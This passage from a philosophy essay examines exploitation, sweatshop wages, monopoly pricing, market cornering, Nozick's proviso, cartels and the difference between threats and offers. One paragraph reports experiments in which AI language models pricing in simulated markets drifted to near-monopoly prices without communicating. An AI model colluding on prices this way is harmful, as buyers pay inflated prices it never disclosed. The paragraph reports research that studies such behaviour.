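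Horton's rescue case, which Muñoz also discusses, is harder to dismiss. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can hold open a small gap and save one, or a bigger gap and save both. Either way, the passer-by will lose both arms. It seems permissible to save neither, since nobody has to give up their arms. But it seems wrong to save only one child when the same sacrifice would save both, even though this is better for that child than saving neither and no worse for the other. If that is right, an act can be better than a permissible one and still be wrong.

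Horton answers that a person who is willing to lose both arms must use the sacrifice to save both children. Horton doesn't think this solves the problem of exploitation. The cases differ in an important way, because saving both children requires no greater sacrifice from the rescuer than saving one, whereas paying a fair wage costs the employer some profit.

Muñoz thinks one explanation can cover both problems. Whether an option is permissible doesn't depend only on how it ranks against the others. Saving nobody is permissible because the rescuer would lose both arms by choosing any alternative. Someone who will lose both arms anyway doesn't have that excuse, so an option can be better than a permissible one and still be wrong. Bailey (2010), in *The Nonworseness Claim and the Moral Permissibility of Better-Than-Permissible Acts*, also argues that an act can be better for others than a permissible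 act without being permissible itself.

Whether someone may refuse a deal can depend on their reason for refusing. A homeowner may refuse to sell because they like the house, but not because of the buyer's race. Similarly, the patient may turn the peasant away because she would rather accept a gift from her husband, but it doesn't follow that she may threaten to turn the peasant away just to get the price down.

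This seems the right place to attack the argument, but the objection is incomplete. Paying the peasant $20,000 instead of $1,100 costs the patient $18,900, so she has an excuse that the rescuer lacks. A critic has to say that giving up part of a gain isn't the same kind of sacrifice as losing one's arms. That is plausible, since she would still be $30,000 better off than without the deal. But someone who thinks she may bargain as hard as she likes won't agree, and the rescue case can't settle that disagreement.

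Guzmán and Munger have a more practical objection. If hiring poor people creates expensive duties, a company can avoid those duties by hiring a few skilled workers, buying robots or investing in financial markets instead. The poor stay unemployed, and the company has done nothing wrong. This is a good reason not to make the duties too expensive, but it doesn't prove that there are none. A duty can exist even if it discourages some people from taking it on, as the duties of marriage presumably do.

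### Domination, disrespect and past injustice

Some philosophers look for a wrong that the deal involves but a refusal to deal would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Sample thinks exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they deal with. They might neglect those people's needs, take advantage of an injustice, or trade in something that shouldn't be for sale. For example, an exploiter treats a starving man's offer of a kidney as a bargain, when respect would mean seeing that he needs help. Viner (2019), in *Rethinking a Defense of Sweatshops*, similarly argues that sweatshop workers don't get the minimum moral treatment that all people deserve.

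But someone who ignores the starving man also neglects his needs. If neglect is the problem, refusing to deal with him is wrong too, and Sample's view ends up close to Horton's.

Nicholas Vrousalis instead argues that exploitation is a form of domination, in which exploiters enrich themselves by using their power over someone to get that person to serve them. Someone who declines to trade doesn't do this. Richard Arneson replies that a sandwich seller profits from hungry customers who would pay nothing if they had brought their own lunch, and nobody minds as long as the price is fair. So it's hard to see how using someone's weakness is wrong unless the terms are also unfair.

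Vrousalis's own example raises another problem. A person is trapped in a pit, and a passer-by could get them out without losing anything. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, compares a passer-by who demands an exploitative price with one who leaves the person to die. Leaving is plausibly worse, though it involves no exploitation. Domination may still be a wrong of its own, but avoiding it can't be all that matters.

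Another approach is to ask why one side is so weak. In *Can Mutually Beneficial Exchanges Be Exploitative?* (2012), the libertarian writer Sheldon Richman describes someone buying a 45-cent stamp from the US post office. The buyer would rather have the stamp than the money. But the government forbids anyone else to deliver first-class mail, so Richman doesn't think the sale is entirely legitimate. The same reasoning would apply to a worker who accepts a terrible job because someone stole their family's land.

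Zwolinski denies that exploitation depends on a past injustice. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. But a rescuer who demands everything a stranded traveller owns exploits the traveller, even if the traveller got lost through bad planning. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures*, a paper published in October 2025, criticises philosophers for defining exploitation one transaction at a time and ignoring the social structure around it. Both points can be true, because an unjust structure can explain why millions of people have to accept bad terms without settling how a particular employer should treat them.

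### Whether workers can agree to an unfair wage

Kates compares sweatshop workers to someone who bakes a cake with a neighbour's oven and ingredients. The cake belongs to both of them. The owner of the oven was free to choose another baker, but that doesn't give the owner the right to decide how much this baker gets. Kates thinks an unfairly low wage likewise keeps from the workers something they already have a claim to. Defenders of sweatshops often describe the wage as help for the workers, and ask why a company that gives some help should have to give more. Kates argues that this wrongly treats the wage like a slice of a cake that one neighbour baked alone and offered to another, who can't complain that the slice is small.

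I find this more convincing than the comparison with marriage, because it explains why the duty begins when the work does. But Kates doesn't say how large each share should be, and the shares are hard to work out if neither side could have produced anything alone. The argument also doesn't obviously help the peasant, who isn't making anything with the patient. Kates accepts that it doesn't generally apply to price gouging, since customers usually haven't helped to make what they buy.

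Powell and Zwolinski's answer works even if Kates is right about the cake. They agree that relationships can create new duties, but think people can waive those duties to get the relationship. A worker owed 6 an hour can agree to take 2 if the alternative is no job. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, also argues that a worker's choice to take a sweatshop job gives governments and boycotters a moral reason not to interfere. He doesn't use this argument to show that the employer is behaving well.

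Ferguson assumes that unfair terms are normally wrong but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. The argument doesn't use the non-worseness claim, which Ferguson treats as part of a separate puzzle called the paradox of exploitation. Ferguson gives the example of a used smartwatch that would have sold for about $75 online. Ferguson considered offering it to a neighbour for $20 but eventually gave it away. If an owner may sell the watch for $75 or give it away, it seems odd that the owner may not sell it for $20. Ferguson thinks the same is true of people's labour.

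An obvious reply is that Ferguson wanted the neighbour to have a bargain, while a sweatshop worker would rather be paid more. Ferguson answers that the buyer may not know what the seller wants, so whether the buyer did wrong would then depend on luck. That might be a problem in the neighbour's case, but it isn't much of one for sweatshops, because the owner knows that the workers aren't accepting low wages as a favour to the company.

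Ferguson's conclusion is also limited to cases where consent is valid. Fraud makes consent invalid, and so does pressure that stops people from thinking clearly. A threat to walk away can also make it invalid if the person making the threat has a duty to help. But Ferguson thinks that many sweatshop workers understand their contracts, have time to think and are dealing with companies that have no duty to hire them. Ferguson concludes that even an unfair wage doesn't wrong these workers.

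### The worker who has to buy a tuxedo

An essay on the internet forum LessWrong, *If all trade is voluntary, then what is "exploitation?"*, defines exploitation as using a stronger bargaining position to impose a great burden on someone for a small benefit to oneself. This definition doesn't depend on what counts as a fair wage. In the essay's main example, a company called Acme makes a badly paid worker wear a particular brand of tuxedo once a month. The tuxedo costs at least $5,000, and the worker is paying for it in instalments. Acme also makes the worker drive an hour to a weekly meeting that could have been an email. The worker puts up with this because the alternative is no job.

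Unlike an unfair price, the tuxedo rule is wasteful. If a seller in the desert raises the price of water by $995, the hiker loses $995 and the seller gains $995. The tuxedo costs the worker $5,000, but suppose it is worth only $500 to Acme. If Acme dropped the rule and cut the worker's pay by $2,000, the company would be $1,500 better off and the worker $3,000 better off. An outsider can therefore object to the tuxedo without knowing what a fair wage would be.

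The worker still prefers the job with the tuxedo to no job, so the non-worseness claim would also count in Acme's defense. But the rescue case fits Acme much better than it fits an employer who pays low wages, because Acme has already decided to hire the worker and could drop the rule with very little trouble. Insisting on the tuxedo is like holding open the small gap when holding open the bigger one would be hardly any more trouble.

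The definition is less clear when the costs aren't in dollars. If costs and benefits mean effects on people's lives, a low wage could also count as exploitation, because an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor worker than to a rich company. If they mean money, the definition doesn't cover even the hiker's case. The definition is more useful for finding improvements that nearly everyone should support. In another example from the essay, a factory won't spend $1,000 on equipment that would reduce the risk of injury by 10 percent. Its workers might gain a lot from the equipment even if the company never agreed to pay American wages.

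### When a wage floor helps

Whether an employer wrongs a worker is a separate question from whether the law should step in. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that people should sometimes allow a wrong because allowing it does more good. If banning sweatshops would leave the workers worse off, one can condemn the owners and still oppose the ban. Conversely, a minimum wage might be a good idea even if employers who pay less aren't doing anything wrong.

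Suppose a worker's labour is worth 10 an hour to an employer, and the worker would accept as little as 2. The employer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 2, and the worker accepts. If the law sets a minimum wage of 6, the worker gets 6, because paying 6 for work worth 10 is still better for the employer than leaving the job empty. A minimum of 11 would end the job, because the employer would have to pay more than the work is worth.

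One floor has to cover many workers, though. The table adds a second worker, who would also accept 2 but whose labour is worth only 5:

| Lowest legal wage | Pay of the worker worth 10 | Pay of the worker worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | No job |
| 11 | No job | No job |

A wage floor of 4 helps both workers, while a floor of 6 helps one at the other's expense. The employer might also offset a higher wage by spending less on safety or inventing rules like Acme's, so a wage floor may not be enough.

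The floor works only if workers can't waive it. Otherwise the employer would make a waiver a condition of the job, and both workers would be back at 2. Kates makes a similar argument against Powell and Zwolinski, that when one worker agrees to less than a fair wage, others holding out for it lose bargaining power, so the waiver isn't a private matter. But the worker willing to accept less may need the job most. In the table, the worker worth 5 has good reason to want an exception to a floor of 6.

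The philosopher Allen Wood suggests giving vulnerable people more resources instead of forbidding the deal. If a public benefit raised what each worker could get without the job from 2 to 4, the employer would have to offer either of them at least 4. Anyone who lost a job would still have the benefit. But taxpayers would have to pay for it, and a poor country may struggle to afford it.

All of this assumes the employer pays much less than the work is worth. The essay *In Defense of Sweatshops* considers a Nicaraguan worker who brings in $2.50 an hour after other costs. A company that had to pay $2.51 would lose a cent an hour and lay the worker off. If competition between employers has already pushed the wage close to $2.50, a wage floor above $2.50 can only eliminate the job. A floor can raise pay without eliminating jobs only when employers have enough market power to keep wages below what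 the work is worth.

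## Monopoly, cornering a market and price agreements

Market power lets employers pay less than work is worth, and it lets sellers charge more than a good costs to make. The extreme case is a monopoly, where one seller faces many buyers. Besides raising prices, a monopoly prevents some deals that would have helped both sides, whereas an unfair bargain between two people still happens and leaves both better off.

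Suppose 100 people in a town might each buy one lamp. The most eager buyer would pay almost 100, the next about 99, and so on down to almost nothing. Economists write this as p = 100 − q, where q is the number of lamps people buy at price p. Each lamp costs 20 to make, including normal pay for everyone who works on it.

If many sellers compete, the price falls to 20, because any seller who charged more would lose customers to one who charged slightly less. Eighty people buy a lamp. The buyer who values it most gains 80 and the one who values it least gains nothing, so the average gain is 40 and the total is 3,200.

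Suppose one company is the only seller and has to charge everyone the same price. It earns the most by charging 60, where it sells 40 lamps and makes 40 on each, for a total of 1,600. (At 59 or 61 it would earn 1,599.) The 40 buyers gain 20 each on average, or 800 in total. The company and its customers together gain 2,400, so 800 of the possible gain is lost.

It disappeared because 40 people who value a lamp at more than 20 but less than 60 no longer buy one. Someone who values a lamp at 50 would pay 35, and the company would make 15 on the sale. But the company can't sell to that person without cutting the price for everyone. To sell a 41st lamp, it must lower the price to 59. It gets 59 from the new customer and loses 1 on each of the other 40 lamps, so its revenue rises by only 19, which is less than the lamp costs to make.

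Every sale at 60 is consensual and benefits both sides. The loss comes entirely from sales that never happen, and the consent rule gives no grounds for criticising their absence because it only covers deals that people make. The non-worseness claim also seems to protect the company from criticism, because the company could have made no lamps at all.

### Charging each buyer a different price

Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. Suppose the company learns the most that each person would pay and charges exactly that. It then sells to everyone who values a lamp at more than 20, so every worthwhile sale takes place. But the company keeps the whole gain of 3,200, and the buyers are no better off than they would be without lamps.

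In one milder version, the company keeps its price of 60 but offers lamps at 40 to people who wouldn't pay 60, perhaps through a student discount. Twenty more people then buy a lamp. They gain 200 between them, the company earns another 400, and the people paying 60 are no worse off.

| Arrangement | Lamps sold | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
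| Monopoly at 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Monopoly at 60, discount price of 40 | 60 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Monopoly, each buyer pays their maximum | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

People who dislike monopoly usually object to both its waste and its unfairness, but these are separate objections. Charging each buyer the most they would pay wastes nothing, so the company should do this if waste is the problem. But it also leaves buyers with the least, so even the single price of 60 is better if the problem is that buyers get too little. The student discount is better than the single price by either standard, though it works only if the company can tell who qualifies and can stop students from reselling their lamps.

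Competition also gives the whole 3,200 to one side, the buyers, yet few people would call that unfair to the sellers. This is probably because the price of 20 already pays the sellers normally for their work, so they don't need a share.

But the example leaves out the cost of inventing the lamp. If inventing it cost 1,000 and rivals could immediately copy the design and sell at 20, the inventor would never recover that money, while a monopolist earning 1,600 would. This is why governments grant patents, which are temporary monopolies on inventions. The patented lamp wastes 800 compared with competition, but buyers are still 800 better off than they would be without the lamp.

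### What a monopolist may charge

In the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Moral Aspects of Monopoly* (1911), the theologian John A. Ryan argued that monopoly isn't wrong in itself, and that its morality depends on the prices a monopolist charges and how it treats its rivals. Earlier theologians had called a monopoly price unjust if it was higher than the competitive price. Ryan thought this rule had suited the Middle Ages but no longer worked, because competition often pushed prices too low for employers to pay workers a living wage.

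By Ryan's own standard, a just price gives a fair return to everyone who helped make the product. This means a living wage for workers, with more for unusual skill or effort, ordinary profits for managers, and the usual rate of interest for investors. If the lamp makers can sell at 20 only by paying starvation wages, and decent wages would raise the cost to 30, then 30 is a just price for a monopolist to charge. A price of 60 would be unjust because the extra 30 pays for nothing that anybody contributed. As an exception, Ryan allows a monopolist that finds a cheaper way to produce to keep some of the savings if it also cuts its price below the competitive level.

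This is more precise than saying a monopolist charges "too much", but Ryan admits that working out a fair return for each person is very difficult in practice. It is especially hard for inventions. Most attempts fail, so a return that looks excessive for one successful lamp might be ordinary once the failures are included.

Ryan also discusses companies that sell below cost in one town to ruin a local rival, and charge high prices elsewhere to pay for it. The customers in that town have no complaint, but Ryan thinks the rival does. The rival has no right to those customers, but it does have a right not to lose them through unjust means, which here are the unjust prices in other towns. A company that lowers its prices everywhere and keeps them low does the rival no injustice. The argument therefore depends on Ryan's view of fair prices, because someone who thinks the company may charge those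 high prices will see the price cuts as the company spending its own money.

### Cornering a market

A person can also create a monopoly by cornering a market, which means buying up everything that other people have for sale. In the *Politics*, Aristotle tells a story about the philosopher Thales, whose critics thought philosophy was useless because it had left him poor. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest. While nobody was bidding against him, he paid small deposits to hire all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios at low rents. When the harvest came, everyone needed a press at once, and Thales rented them out on whatever terms he liked.

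Aristotle gives no figures, but suppose there were 80 presses, that the growers' demand was again p = 100 − q, and that a press cost nothing to run. Competing owners would have rented out all 80 at 20 each. If Thales had paid 5 for each press, or 400 in total, he could have done the same, collecting 1,600 and making 1,200 from his forecast alone. But he would have made more by renting out only 50 presses at 50 each and leaving 30 idle, which would have brought in 2,500 and left him with 2,100. The growers' gain would have fallen from 3,200 to 1,250, and the combined gain of Thales and the growers would have fallen by 1,050.

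Thales's profit has two sources. He earned the first 1,200 by being right about the harvest, and he would have lost his deposits if he had been wrong. He made the other 900 by holding back presses that growers wanted to use, which a person can object to while still admiring his forecast.

Aristotle calls this method a universal principle of business and notes that some cities used it to raise money. He also tells of a Sicilian who bought all the iron from the mines, became the only seller and made a 200 percent profit without raising the price much. The ruler, Dionysius, let him keep the money but threw him out of Syracuse.

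Cornering a market is usually difficult because the price rises as someone buys more, and the last owners can hold out for a very high price. Thales avoided this by acting before anyone else cared about presses. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each owner sells believing they can easily buy more from the others.

In financial markets, a corner can trap people who have promised to deliver something they don't yet own. Suppose traders promise in autumn to deliver 1,000 sacks of onions in March at $3 a sack, expecting to buy them for less nearer the time. Someone quietly buys up those promises and nearly every onion in the city. In March, the traders have to buy the onions from the same person they owe them to. A sack might be worth $3 to a cook, but the traders will pay nearly as much as it would cost them to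 break their promise or bring onions in from elsewhere.

The best-known modern example involves silver. In the 1970s, the Texas oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt began buying silver and contracts for its future delivery. By one estimate, they came to hold about a third of the world's privately held silver. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980. The jeweller Tiffany called such hoarding "unconscionable" in a newspaper advertisement. Families responded to the high prices by selling their old coins and cutlery for melting, and the New York exchange restricted new purchases. By 27 March the price was down to about $11, and the Hunts, who had borrowed heavily, couldn't pay their brokers. They maintained that they had only wanted protection against inflation, but in 1988 a jury found that they had conspired to corner the market.

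Everyone who sold silver to the Hunts did so willingly, and many got an excellent price. The people with a complaint were those who needed silver later and had no alternatives left because of earlier sales between other people. Each sale was harmless by itself, so checking sales one at a time will miss the problem.

### Nozick's proviso

Nozick saw that a string of voluntary transfers could end with one person owning something everyone needs. His proviso in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* addresses this by adapting Locke's condition that someone who takes an unowned thing must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, taking an unowned thing doesn't create a permanent property right if losing the use of it makes other people worse off, unless the owner compensates them.

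The proviso also restricts what people may do with their property after they acquire it. If nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all either. In Nozick's main example, a person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The same is true if someone owns one of several water holes and the others dry up through no fault of theirs. Nozick adds that the case would be different if the owner's hole survived because the owner had taken special precautions, which is close to Sidgwick's exception for foresight. Similarly, the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

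He treats a medical researcher differently. The researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on terms of the researcher's choosing. A patient who can't pay may die, just like the thirsty traveller. But other people can still get the same chemicals, so the researcher hasn't taken anything away from them. The drug also wouldn't exist without the researcher, unlike the water, which would be there even without the owner of the water hole.

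Nozick also considers someone who finds a natural substance in a remote place and discovers that it cures a disease. At first this person makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, somebody else probably would have found it, so the finder's rights might weaken. He gives the same reason for putting a time limit on patents and for letting people who independently make the same invention use and sell it.

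This is a real moral difference, and it explains why many people think worse of a person who fences off a spring than of one who discovers a cure. But it doesn't settle how the researcher should treat a dying patient. The proviso also barely restricts ordinary monopolies. The lamp company took nothing its customers were using, so under the proviso it may charge 60, or charge each buyer the most they would pay. Nozick expected this, since he thought a free market wouldn't violate the proviso.

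### Worse off than what?

To apply the proviso, one has to choose a baseline against which to compare people's present position. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* separates two readings. On the undemanding reading, the owner of a thing violates the proviso only if someone is worse off than they would be in a world with no ownership at all. On the demanding reading, it is enough that someone is worse off than they would be if that particular thing had stayed unowned.

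Suppose a traveller's life would be worth 10 in a world without property and is worth 100 now, thanks to medicine, trade and everything else that property has made possible. The owner of the only water hole demands a price that reduces that value to 15. On the undemanding reading, the traveller has no complaint, because 15 is more than 10. On the demanding reading, the traveller would have drunk for free and stayed at 100, so the owner has made the traveller much worse off.

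The paper argues that Nozick meant the undemanding reading. He lists the benefits of private property as a whole, says the baseline is so low that only catastrophes will violate the proviso, and chooses examples about life and death rather than, for example, someone who owns all the emeralds. The paper also uses a case from the philosopher Joachim Wündisch, in which someone tired of high timber prices claims a forest and starts selling wood. Two existing loggers lose money, but it would be strange if the newcomer owed them compensation. This case supports the undemanding reading less than it seems to, because Nozick explicitly says that losses from new competition don't count, and a supporter of the demanding reading could keep that exception.

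The undemanding reading is a convincing account of what Nozick meant, but as a moral rule it allows far too much. Mises Wire reports the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that the rule would let one person control all the property in a society, provided everyone else was slightly better off than with no private property. That person could take all the land and hire everybody else at a wage just high enough to meet the condition.

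The demanding reading has the opposite problem. According to the philosopher David Schmidtz, virtually nobody believes that taking a scarce thing could satisfy it. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* accepts a similar result and concludes that nobody has ever come to own a natural resource.

Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) argues that whether someone is worse off should be judged against the way things are now, and that Nozick's case fails once he has to use this baseline. But the baseline protects whatever people currently have, including a monopolist's profits. If a government ended the lamp monopoly, the company would be worse off than it is now, yet it isn't obvious that it should be compensated.

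### Cartels

Several sellers can also get a monopoly's profits by forming a cartel, an agreement not to compete. Suppose four lamp makers each promise to make only 10 lamps and charge 60. Each earns 400, and buyers pay the same price as under the monopoly. Unlike a corner, a cartel is an open agreement among all its members, so it meets the consent rule both when the sellers agree and whenever someone buys a lamp.

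Cartels are fragile because each member gains by cheating. A maker who secretly charged 59 could take all the customers and earn 1,599 until the others noticed. In *Are Antitrust Laws Immoral?* (1998), Elzinga describes one way to discourage this: each member hands over a deposit that goes to the others if it cuts its price. He also describes cartels that divide the country among their members, and cartels that choose the winner of a contract in advance and have the other members submit fake high bids.

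Elzinga was replying to the libertarian writer Jeffrey Tucker, who held that supporters of antitrust law (the law against monopolies and cartels) have the moral burden of proof. The libertarian argument starts from what each seller may do alone. A lamp maker may charge 60, make only 10 lamps and tell other people his plans. Buyers have no right to a cheaper lamp, so four makers who promise each other to do these things take nothing from anyone. The economist Murray Rothbard compared a cartel to a partnership. If four people may pool their savings in one company that sets one price, it seems odd that four companies may not do the same. Libertarians add that high prices attract new sellers, so a cartel won't last unless the government protects it.

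Elzinga replies that cartels deceive their customers. Members present themselves as independent rivals, and buyers never learn that the sellers have divided up the market or that the bids are fake. He calls this bearing false witness, which the Bible forbids. This is a strong objection to fake bids, which can't work without deception, but a weaker one to price fixing in general, because a cartel could announce its agreement publicly and still charge the agreed price.

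Elzinga also objects that cartels force buyers into an artificial choice between paying the cartel's price and going without. Every seller offers that choice, but a buyer can normally try another shop. He thinks free enterprise includes buyers' freedom to shop around as well as sellers' freedom to make contracts. He accepts that new sellers eventually weaken a monopoly but asks how long customers should have to wait.

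The lamp example suggests a better reply. Compared with competition, the agreement costs buyers 2,400 and gives the makers only 1,600. Only the makers consented to it. Buyers accept a price of 60 only because the makers have already withdrawn their offers at 20. A libertarian can still insist that buyers had no right to those offers, but that defence rests entirely on the makers' rights, because the argument that agreements make people better off counts against this one.

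Rothbard's comparison also leaves out a difference between cartels and many real companies. People who form a company may produce something more cheaply together, while a cartel leaves four separate factories working as before and changes only the price. But a merger that lowers costs can still leave buyers worse off. If the four makers merged and could then make lamps for nothing, their most profitable price would be 50. The total gain would rise from 3,200 to 3,750, but the buyers' share would fall from 3,200 to 1,250.

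Under American law, people who fix prices can spend up to ten years in prison, and companies can face fines of $100 million or more, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law forbids the agreement whatever the price, so members of a cartel can't defend themselves by showing that their prices were reasonable. Ryan would presumably want to know whether they were, but the law avoids his difficult question about fair returns.

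### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose two lamp shops face each other in a town where 40 people a day would buy a lamp at 60. Lamps cost the shops 20 each, and each shop sells 20 a day for a profit of 800. If one cuts its price to 59, it gets all the customers and earns an extra 760 that day. But if the other then sells at cost for a week, the first shop loses its daily profit of 800 for seven days. Both owners may foresee this and keep their prices at 60 without ever speaking, which economists call tacit collusion. The FTC says that a company may match a competitor's price if it does so without any agreement or coordination.

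Recent experiments have found that software can end up with high prices in a similar way. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four AI language models set prices in a simulated market for 200 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate. Over 20 runs for each model, all-Claude markets got 79 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, all-Gemini markets 72 percent and all-DeepSeek markets 24 percent. All-GPT markets earned slightly less than competitive profits, mostly because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Lee used only the cheapest models from each company. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that prices also varied with the number of sellers and were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 percent with three and 3 percent with five. High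 prices don't prove that the models are threatening each other with price wars, however. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy and watched how its rival responded. Of nine language models that had instructions but no special training for the game, only one punished the cut.

If nobody is enforcing the high price, there may be no agreement, even a silent one, to break up. Yet buyers who pay 60 lose just as much as they would to a cartel. Elzinga's complaint about false witness doesn't apply, because no seller has pretended anything. Anyone who thinks these buyers have a grievance has to object to the price itself, and then has to ask how high a price may be, which cartel law doesn't specify.

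## How threats differ from offers

A monopolist profits because buyers have few alternatives, whereas a robber makes the victim's alternatives worse. Suppose a robber points a gun at a passer-by with $100 and says, "Your money or your life." The passer-by would much rather lose $100 than die, and the robber would rather have the money than a murder charge. So once the robber has made the threat, both of them prefer payment to refusal. If consent just means saying yes, the consent rule permits this exchange.

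The obvious reply is that the passer-by was better off before the robber turned up. Like Nozick's proviso, this reply depends on a baseline, here for judging whether a proposal helps or harms the person who receives it. The consent rule needs such a baseline, but it is hard to say which one is right.

The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a drug company selling a life-saving treatment could truthfully use the robber's words, "Your money or your life." Whether someone proposes to act or to refrain from acting doesn't settle it either. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the legal scholar Robert Hale (1923) imagines a motorist who demands $1,000 to steer around a pedestrian. Most people would call this a threat, even though the motorist only proposes to leave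 the steering wheel alone if not paid.

### Expected and moral baselines

Most of the modern debate goes back to Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On his account, slightly simplified, the robber coerces the passer-by if all of the following are true:

- The robber wants to stop the passer-by from keeping the wallet.
- The robber says that keeping it will lead to a shooting, which makes keeping it worse than handing it over.
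- The passer-by believes this.
- The passer-by hands over the wallet, at least partly to avoid the shooting.

On this view, a robber whose victim refuses to comply has only attempted coercion. Nozick counts a proposal as a threat, rather than an offer, if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would be in the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

In one of Nozick's cases, a man is drowning and the only person nearby will save him for a price. This is an offer if people normally let strangers drown. But if people normally save strangers for free, the rescuer is threatening to withhold help that the man could have counted on, even though he is in the same danger in both situations.

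"Expected" can mean what people predict or what they may morally demand. The robber's proposal is a threat in either sense, since passers-by usually keep their wallets and ought to. The choice of meaning matters when an owner who beats a slave every day for no reason proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some disagreeable task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave, and "threat" is surely the better description.

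Nozick gives a case against always using the moral baseline. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. If the dealer morally ought to sell the addict nothing, even the new terms give the addict more than the moral baseline does, yet Nozick thinks the dealer is making a threat. He therefore uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, which has no beatings, while the addict prefers the usual one, in which a dose costs $20 and requires no task.

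| Case | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen | Nozick's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Drug dealer | Threat | Offer | Threat |

The expected baseline wrongly counts some ordinary price increases as threats. If a baker raises the price of bread after charging the same for years, customers are worse off than they expected to be, but the baker has only made a less attractive offer. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, credits this objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

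The appeal to preferences has its own problem. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the two baselines conflict. But if they always matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an electricity company coerces its customers whenever it proposes to cut off people who don't pay, because customers would prefer free electricity.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

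In a 1987 book, Wertheimer relied on the moral baseline alone. He held that a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions. First, the proposer says that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because the proposer will violate their rights. Second, the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the second condition. A threat to trample someone's flowers doesn't entitle them to give in and kill, but a threat to cut off their arm may entitle them to give in and damage a car.

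Two cases from *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) show why rights seem to matter. In the first, a private pharmacist asks a patient who urgently needs medicine for $50, a reasonable price that the patient can easily afford. In the second, the state pays the pharmacist to give the medicine away, but the pharmacist demands $50 anyway. Both patients have the same choice, but only the corrupt pharmacist's patient could fairly demand the money back, because that patient already had a right to the medicine.

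Wertheimer's test therefore can't classify the drowning man's case until someone decides whether the rescuer has a duty to save him. The same goes for Locke's ship without an anchor. If the other captain is free to sail away, his high price is an offer, even if it is greedy, but if he has a duty to help, he is threatening to break that duty unless he is paid.

The test also implies that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I'll shoot" isn't coercing the gunman, as long as the officer has a right to shoot. Many people find this strange, since the officer is using the same technique as a robber. Garnett answers that "coercion" has two uses. When people are judging whether someone did wrong or whether an agreement is valid, what counts as coercion depends on rights. But people also use the word for the misfortune of having to serve another person's will. In one of Garnett's examples,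 someone threatens to leave a devoted partner unless the partner cuts ties with a religious community. The threat violates no right, because nobody has a right to another person's love, but the partner who gives in has still suffered something worse than an ordinary hard choice.

### The circularity problem

The moral baseline creates a difficulty for the consent rule, which relies on agreement to make a deal acceptable. The passer-by's agreement doesn't count because the robber made a threat, and it was a threat because the passer-by had a right to both the wallet and life. If the passer-by has these rights because they never freely agreed to give them up, the argument is circular, since deciding whether an agreement was free requires knowing what rights the person had. So some of the rights used to judge whether consent is valid must come from something other than consent.

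Hale pointed out in 1923 that if people call pressure coercive only when it is unjustified, they can't then condemn it for being coercive. Zimmerman applied the point to wages. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick claims that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman objects that socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether such wage offers are coercive because they thought the answer would help them judge capitalism. If Nozick is right, they have to judge capitalism before they can answer, so the answer can't help them judge it.

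A defender of consent can accept most of this. On Nozick's theory, consent only transfers or waives rights that people already have. This makes the consent rule much less simple than it looked, though not circular. Two people who disagree about who owns a water hole will also disagree about whether its price is an offer or a threat, and telling them to respect consent won't settle the disagreement.

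Defenders can also point out that nearly every moral theory gives people a right not to be shot or beaten, so we can condemn the robber and the slave owner without first settling the theory of property. This agreement covers the most serious threats, but not the drowning man's case, where people disagree about the duty to help.

Zimmerman tries to avoid moral terms by asking whether the proposer is keeping the recipient from something better. Suppose a destitute person on an island accepts work for very low pay because the employer prevents anyone from building a boat. The job is better than having no job on the island but worse than being able to leave, which the employer prevents. Zimmerman calls this a coercive offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the ban on boats, rather than the offer, coerces the worker, but the account explains what is wrong on either view.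 It also applies to the slave's case, since the owner is keeping the slave from a life without beatings.

This account has more trouble with locks. A baker who locks the shop at night keeps hungry people from bread they could otherwise eat. A natural way to distinguish the baker from the employer on the island is to say that the baker has a right to lock the door, but that reintroduces rights.

### How a threat changes the split

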